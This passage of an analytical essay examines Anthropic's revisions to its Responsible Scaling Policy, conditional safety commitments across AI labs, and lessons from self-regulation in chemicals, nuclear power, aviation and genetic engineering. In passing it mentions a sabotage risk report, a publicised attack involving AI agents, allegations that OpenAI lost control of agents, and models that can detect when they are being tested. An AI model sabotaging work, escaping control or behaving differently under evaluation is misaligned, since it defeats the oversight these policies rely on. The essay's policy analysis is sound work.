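|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Sets out the safety levels and the promise to pause |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Keeps the promise; replaces preset tests with a general case that a model is far enough from danger; allows six months between rounds of testing instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds new danger thresholds; drops a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below it |
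| May 2025 | 2.2 | No longer requires third-level security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of competitors; adds public goals and regular risk reports |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Redefines some thresholds; gives trustees a say over outside reviews; lets fewer employees see fully unredacted reports |

Some of these changes were reasonable. Anthropic said the three-month interval had forced its teams to run tests frequently instead of improving them. In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its own policy, which few companies do voluntarily. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. But the new policy also doubled the testing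 interval that Anthropic had just exceeded, and dropped a fixed safety margin that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish.

The promise to pause was also looser than it sounds. A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the 2026 rewrite covered the case where a model needed stricter safeguards that were not yet ready. The company would then act promptly to reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels", and would itself decide what was acceptable.

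### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it released version 3.0 on 24 February. The thresholds it had hoped would show clearly when a model had become dangerous turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

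The government had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need were probably beyond any single company's ability. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

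Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe that the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but the people deciding whether a model was dangerous knew how much the company would lose if they decided it was.

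Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had made this kind of judgement when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was a sensible precaution and demanded much less of the company than a pause would have.

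The pressure didn't disappear with version 3.0, because the thresholds still have consequences. Anthropic now considers the research threshold met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably because AI is doing more of the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

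Anthropic had revised its definition of this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. The company said the threshold had been hard to put into practice, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid a bad result. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. Even if it acts honestly, a company that measures 1.97 against a limit of 2 and can edit the definition has a lot of room for judgement.

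### Promises that depend on competitors

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in three situations, the first two of which concern models that cross the research threshold.

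- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own, it will match or exceed their level of safety, and will delay until it does.
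- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it for a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

This list doesn't include a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that critics of self-regulation worry about most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

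A conditional promise can do more to slow a race than an unconditional one. In the earlier example of two labs, if lab A promises to wait whatever happens, lab B gets 52 by releasing early and 40 by waiting, so it releases early. If A instead promises to wait only as long as B does, and can see what B is doing, B still gets 40 by waiting but only 28 by releasing early, so it waits.

But each lab has to be able to see what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. If every lab waits for strong evidence that the others are being cautious before being cautious itself, they may all keep going. Outside evaluators with access to several labs could help, provided the labs let them share what they learn.

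Anthropic's rivals also attach conditions to their safety commitments. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

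OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix could lead to much the same result when a rival is careless, even though the clause sets out when OpenAI may be less careful because of such a rival and the appendix covers when Anthropic must be more careful because its rivals are careful or far behind. Suppose a fourth company releases a highly autonomous model with poor safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own rules, Google could decide not to adopt its planned measures, and Anthropic could no longer say that all its competitors were careful. These three fairly cautious companies could all lower their standards without breaking a promise.

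Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what others do. If a risk report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees oversee the company's mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer decide.

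### A second framework for the law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so it might have made Anthropic's detailed policy enforceable. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that it contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers Calvin's criticisms and a reply from Amodei, who defended both this framework and the rewritten scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

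Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents because they define catastrophic risk in their own way and impose duties the policy doesn't cover. A lawyer would probably advise any company to do the same, because a company that can be fined for breaking its most ambitious promises has a reason to stop making them.

The state can therefore punish Anthropic for breaking its thin compliance framework, but probably not for abandoning the detailed document, which it did less than two months after the law took effect. An audit wouldn't help much either. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with the framework, because the framework is easy to follow.

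### An honest correction or a broken promise?

Anthropic presents version 3.0 as a correction. It argues that the danger to the public depends on every frontier developer, so if the most careful one stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also made the change openly and explained it at length before it reached the higher levels, when it could have kept the old wording and quietly interpreted it to require less.

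Critics see the same events as proof that voluntary promises fail once they constrain a company. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding billion-dollar training runs at a company whose promises reduced its returns. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those people presumably included some of Anthropic's recruits, since Amodei says many joined because of the company's responsible practices.

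The two readings are hard to separate because both predict that the company would change the policy as the thresholds came near. Anthropic did learn some things between 2023 and 2026, especially about how poorly tests measure danger. But the argument about careless competitors was not new, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and anyone could have foreseen that some of them might not stop. The policy probably changed because stopping had become a realistic possibility and far more money was at stake.

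So the correction may well have been sincere, and Karnofsky's candour counts in its favour, but sincerity isn't much help to people outside the company. The promise to pause was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when pausing would set the company back. The public can't rely on such a promise if the company can withdraw it once it expects a large setback.

Gallagher and Anthropic agree on more than their tone suggests, since both describe something close to supervised self-regulation. Gallagher thinks the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. Anthropic says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

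### Which promises companies kept

Developers have kept many promises. In the study by Wang and colleagues, at least one company got full marks on six of the eight White House commitments. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, as its policy required. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biological weapons. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies have since installed similar filters.

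Anthropic has also met some of the public goals it set in place of the pause. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, it finished a system for finding ways around its own biological filters. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it said in advance what would count as success.

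Many of these promises were also good for business. Rewards for reporting security flaws are cheap compared with a serious breach. Safety reports reassure large customers, and companies avoid bad publicity by finding flaws in their filters before criminals do. Companies would probably have done some of this without promising to.

The biological filters are the best counterexample. They use computing power and sometimes block honest scientists, and hardly any customer would pay extra for them. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists them among the safety measures that cost Anthropic commercially, along with its support for SB 53 and the delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

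The filters and the pause differ mostly in how much they would hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic says it could introduce its third level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. If it had paused while competitors carried on, it could have lost its place at the frontier. Companies seem willing to keep promises that hurt their business, as long as they know roughly how much harm to expect and can withstand it.

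On 30 November 2026, Anthropic slowed down though no promise clearly required it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports Amodei's announcement that the company had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes only a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would leave the company free to use them internally.

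Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He also wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, which again suggests how cautious a company thinks it can be on its own.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise shows that a short, voluntary delay needn't frighten investors, but one morning's trading doesn't prove that they reward caution. They may have liked the prospect of better protection against theft. Anthropic says it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, when a competitor may have a new model on sale.

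## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power, aviation and genetic engineering

Anthropic announced its delay and its 14-day wait less than a week ago, so nobody knows yet whether such promises last. Other industries have regulated their own dangerous technology for decades, long enough for economists to count accidents and measure pollution. The results range from very good to possibly worse than having no self-regulation.

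### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so a careful company could do little to save its own reputation.

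In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. It had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to follow certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. For example, each company had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

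Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

This could go wrong in two ways. The worst polluters had the most to gain from membership, so they might join to hide among better companies (adverse selection). Companies might also make less effort after joining, because membership protected them from criticism (moral hazard). Supporters hoped that regular meetings, embarrassment and shared know-how would improve members' behaviour without formal penalties.

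King and Lenox tested these predictions using a public register in which American factories must report their toxic chemical releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release and compared that with its actual releases.

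Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that looked for changes when a firm joined or left, partly because few firms did either. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that it reduced pollution. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the same years, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement that its programme may have done nothing to cause.

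Firms that join a self-regulation programme such as Responsible Care may differ from other firms in ways that researchers can't see. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain how they dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their study. For example, local officials might press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes Dow more likely to join the programme. That pressure has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if pollution changes there too, membership is a more likely explanation. The method assumes that Dow doesn't copy cleaner equipment from one plant to the other.

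*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

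The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. Another method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates show fewer accidents.

One likely reason for the difference is who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, while fumes mostly affect the neighbours. The companies followed the same codes and faced no penalties in either case, but they seem to have done better where carelessness would have cost them money. AI developers' record on voluntary promises seems to follow a roughly similar pattern.

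### What outside audits added

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002. Quality Digest reports that performance had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. From 2005, members needed certification from an outside body. King and Lenox had hoped that such a change would make the programme work.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest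 improvement, though probably not a large one.

Quality Digest suggests one explanation. Auditors had less to add by 2002, when only 25 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required, down from 87 per cent in 1988. They also certified a company's management system, which can be well run even if its targets are unambitious. For example, an auditor would have no grounds for objection if a company planned to use less office paper and did so.

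AI companies promised under the White House accord to hire auditors, but they also set their own standards, which gives reason to doubt that those auditors can be relied on.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nine months later, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Other power stations could replace nuclear ones, so an accident at the worst plant could lead to the closure of the best. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

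By 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up and discussing the results. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and management. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that Ball expects in a government regulator of AI.

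Inspectors then gave the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a closed room and showed them everyone's grades. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote an executive who described this to Rees as "management by embarrassment". He said that those with the best plants received praise and a plaque, while those with the worst had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

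Poor grades also cost plants money, because the industry's mutual insurer could look at the grades and charged safer plants lower premiums. The insurer required plants to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight. Trout wants something similar for AI.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could shut a plant down. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO met the agency regularly and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

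INPO's best-known test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where operators slept on duty. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. They inspected the plant again, and INPO's president wrote to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but the problems continued. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

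INPO had been complaining for more than two years before the regulator, the NRC, closed the plant. Peer pressure removed the executives only after that closure, though people in the industry often tell this story as proof of INPO's power.

INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, and Rees noticed their tactful wording. Chief executives worried about the risks of putting blunt criticism in writing, so INPO's staff held back. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, said this made discussions more candid. The public never had access to the reports and had to rely on the NRC's own inspections. Anyone who wants assessments of AI companies to be both frank and public will face the same problem, and AI has no equivalent of the NRC.

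### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American nuclear plants have had no major accident since Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned shutdowns became less common and fell most at the plants that had been most prone to them. Plants also ran much more of the time, and their output rose from less than 50 per cent of the maximum in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010.

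Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major reason for this, and they are probably right. But almost every utility joined at once, which left no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe this as a general difficulty in studying self-regulation in concentrated industries. After 1979, the NRC also altered its oversight, a few experienced companies took over many of the plants, and some states began to reward owners for reliable operation. The evidence for INPO's success is therefore weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure to reduce pollution.

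INPO has also missed safety problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had earlier let the owner postpone an inspection that would probably have found the damage, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced that decision. The plant came close to a serious accident even though both INPO and a powerful regulator inspected it.

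### Did the profit motive make reactors less safe?

From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these plants before and after the sale, using the unsold plants to allow for nationwide trends. She found that safety had improved, although critics had expected the new owners to neglect it.

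The plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the sudden power changes that indicate a malfunction. Their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity, which might have been expected to lead to more accidents. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they don't support the critics' fears.

Hausman's explanation is that unsafe plants lose money. Taylor and Wolak give running costs of about $15 per megawatt-hour and typical market prices of $50 to $60. At a price of $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $40,000 an hour above its running costs, so a shutdown costs its owner almost $1 million a day. A company facing that loss will pay for good maintenance, while a utility that could recover its costs from customers anyway had less reason to do so.

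This is some of the best evidence that market incentives can deliver safety. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers similarly concluded that the long-term safety records of American airlines and railways improved after deregulation, but warned that rapid changes in staff and management could create new dangers.

But the same profits can make an owner reluctant to shut a reactor down. Electricity prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, our reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour, as much as it earns in three ordinary days. Taylor and Wolak worry that an owner might keep a plant running at such times despite a safety problem that would normally shut it down. A release deadline may affect an AI company in the same way. Most weeks the company gains by fixing an unreliable system, but stopping a test in the week before a rival's launch could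 be very expensive.

Hausman adds two caveats that weaken the case for leaving safety to the market. First, she measured minor events because nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown. A plant's owner would not pay the full cost of a meltdown. Second, the result depended on a strict regulator that could close unsafe plants. It therefore shows that profit and safety can go together under a regulator like the NRC, but not that profit can replace the regulator.

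Nuclear plants also don't compete to be first to market. A reactor can normally sell all its electricity at the market price even if a neighbouring plant started up a month earlier, whereas an AI developer that releases its model a month after a competitor may lose customers permanently.

### Aviation: Boeing checks its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on aircraft makers to help certify their own aircraft, because it can't employ enough engineers to check every part. It authorises some of the makers' employees to act on its behalf. Around the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

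Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, after Airbus began taking orders for a more fuel-efficient rival. It fitted larger engines to the 737, a design the FAA first certified in 1967, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The software relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

That sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

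The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* lists five themes, with production pressure first. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required the airline's pilots to train in a simulator.

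A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, although federal guidelines assume pilots will react within four. Business Jet Traveler reports that no rule required Boeing to share this result with the FAA or its customers, but that the committee thought the omission inexcusable. In some cases, Boeing employees acting for the FAA had raised concerns inside the company but not passed them on to the agency.

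The Boeing employees who held the FAA's authority might have kept quiet because the company paid their salaries and decided on their promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House committee replied that the rules were flawed if a compliant model could crash twice in five months. An AI company could likewise follow its published safety framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

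### Why flying became safer anyway

Self-certification has not made flying dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, one died for every 13.7 million. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while manufacturers continued to help certify their own aircraft.

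Better engines, navigation and pilot training account for much of this. Aviation also learns from its failures unusually well. In the United States, an independent board with no power to regulate or fine anyone investigates each serious accident and publishes the causes. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. AI has no equivalent of the accident board. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but needed OpenAI's cooperation.

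Penalties for a serious failure can be severe. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, and American airlines couldn't fly passengers in it for 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf, and added protections for those employees against pressure from their managers.

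Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. If losses of $20 billion and a new law didn't quickly change how Boeing worked, the smaller penalties that AI developers face may not quickly change how they work either.

### Genetic engineering: a pause that held

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and spread, so he postponed the experiment.

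In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and to leave the most dangerous ones alone. For the riskier experiments they resumed, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

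The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. Committees at each university reviewed proposed experiments, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose federal grants. In the early 1980s, the NIH took funding away from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the necessary approval.

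Genetic engineering is the only one of the four cases in which people acted before there had been an accident. The effect of their precautions is also the hardest to measure. No epidemic followed, but later research suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s. It is therefore unclear whether the precautions prevented a disaster.

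Pausing was fairly easy at the time. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of the leading scientists knew one another. Most depended on public grants, so a few funding agencies could punish anyone who cheated. A scientist who waited seven months might lose a discovery to a rival but would not go out of business.

That soon changed. Genentech, the first big company based on the technique, opened in 1976, and several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA in this work before the NIH had certified it as safe. They said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The breach was minor, but it came within three years of the moratorium, as soon as there was a valuable product to compete for.

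The pause was also far from democratic. Scientists, some of whom hoped to avoid stricter laws, organised the conference and chose most of the guests. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had not been consulted, temporarily halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research in the city, including at Harvard. Lazar and Pascal's objection to AI companies deciding for everyone would also apply to the scientists' pause, even though that decision was cautious.

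### When companies do what they promise

Famous cases of self-regulation are few, but ordinary factories often make promises about safety. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency under a policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected them. Short and Toffel examined whether these facilities went on to comply better.

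Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had volunteered under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted to remove the threat. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could usefully supplement ordinary enforcement but couldn't replace it.

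The White House accord fits these findings badly. Six companies signed it shortly after a series of embarrassing incidents, and no federal agency regularly inspects them. Short and Toffel's results would favour routine inspections for everyone and less reliance on promises made in a crisis. But a factory that emits too much smoke is very different from an AI laboratory, and most of the violations were probably minor.

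King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion from the chemical industry, suggesting that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties. An industry body is poorly placed to punish its own members, and an outsider who can't judge their performance won't know whom to punish. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King and Lenox's research, adds that successful programmes give members a way to revise the rules.

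Five conditions seem to explain most of what happened in the four industries.

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Aircraft making | Genetic engineering, 1974–76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One member's failure hurts all** | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes; one accident could end the industry | Partly; Airbus could gain from Boeing's troubles | Yes; scientists feared strict laws |
| **Few members** | 130 to 160 firms in the 1990s | 26 utilities by 2010 | Two large makers of passenger jets | A small number of laboratories |
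| **Failures are visible** | Accidents, yes; pollution only through a public register | Yes, including minor shutdowns | Crashes, yes; design flaws, no | Possibly not |
| **Somebody inspects** | Members assessed themselves until certification became compulsory | Yes, both INPO and the NRC | Largely the manufacturer's own staff | University committees from 1976 |
| **The state can punish** | Under pollution law, but not for breaking the code | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA can ground an aircraft | The NIH can withdraw grants |

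Nuclear power is the only industry that meets all five conditions, and it has the strongest reputation for self-regulation. Genetic engineering did well without visible failures, probably because nobody had much to gain from cheating. That suggests another condition, that breaking the rules must not be too profitable.

### How AI compares

AI companies share a reputation to some extent, as Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges. But utilities feared for their survival because the country could do without nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak contrast them with banks, which most politicians considered essential despite public anger after 2008. AI looks more like banking in this respect. A government that believes it is competing with China is unlikely to close every American lab after an accident at one of them.

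There are also few frontier developers, which should make it easier to agree on rules and notice who breaks them. But utilities could help a struggling nuclear plant in another state without losing customers to it. If Anthropic lent OpenAI 20 engineers to improve OpenAI's test environments, it would help its main competitor and might reveal its own methods. Developers in China and Europe could also stay outside an American self-regulatory body.

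Nuclear plants can't easily hide a shutdown, because the electricity stops. Some AI failures are also very visible, such as the Hugging Face attack, which made news around the world. But California alleges that OpenAI kept quiet about most of the cases in which it lost control of agents.

The evaluators Anthropic has let into its offices are AI's closest equivalent to INPO's inspectors. They may see as much, but they know less about what to look for. INPO's teams inspected reactors whose design had changed little for decades, and they could compare each control room with dozens of others. AI evaluators study a new model every few months, so INPO's two-year interval between inspections would be far too long. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them.

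AI falls furthest short on the last of the five conditions, at least in the United States. No federal agency can take a model out of use the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. California can ask a court to change how OpenAI works, but that may take years. The European Commission has stronger powers, since it can fine developers and require them to withdraw models from the European market.

Genetic engineering suggests that voluntary restraint also depends on how much a pause would sacrifice, and AI does badly on this condition too. Berg and his colleagues postponed some experiments, while a frontier AI developer that pauses could lose billions of dollars in sales. Asilomar is therefore a poor guide to whether AI companies will stop voluntarily, though it is still a good example of how to match precautions to danger.

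### Other cases and a matter of time

Four cases can't establish a general rule. People remember INPO and Asilomar because they seemed to work. Economists studied Responsible Care partly because American factories have to report their pollution, but in most industries nobody collects the data that would show self-regulation failing.

Self-regulation failed in some less famous cases. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess much of their own risk. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. American electricity companies opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. These failures support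 the view that self-regulation needs the backing of a public authority, though there are probably counterexamples.

Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Comparing these industries with others could therefore make self-regulation look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger avoided much of this problem by comparing plants within one industry, so their result deserves more weight than any story about a single company.

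The most worrying difference between these cases and AI may be speed. The US chemical industry adopted Responsible Care almost five years after Bhopal and did not require outside certification for another 16 years. INPO opened within nine months of Three Mile Island, but it needed about eight years, and the NRC's help, to force out the managers of a badly run plant. If AI companies founded a similar body in January 2027 and it progressed at the same rate, it would not force out a badly run company's managers until around 2035.

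## Do safety fixes arrive in time?

A fix that takes eight years can still arrive in time if the technology changes as slowly as nuclear reactors did. Unsafe cars and ozone depletion are better cases for studying timing, because people knew about both dangers years before the fixes were widely used.

### Seat belts and airbags

| | Seat belts | Airbags |
|---|---|---|
| **First available** | 1949, when the American carmaker Nash offered lap belts | 1953, when the American engineer John Hetrick patented an early design |
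| **Makers try to sell them** | Ford from 1955; Volvo, with a three-point belt, from 1959 | General Motors, from 1974 to 1976 |
| **US law requires them in new cars** | 1968 | 1997, after the government cancelled an earlier order |
| **General use** | The 1990s and 2000s, after states made people wear them | The 2000s and 2010s, as older cars left the road |

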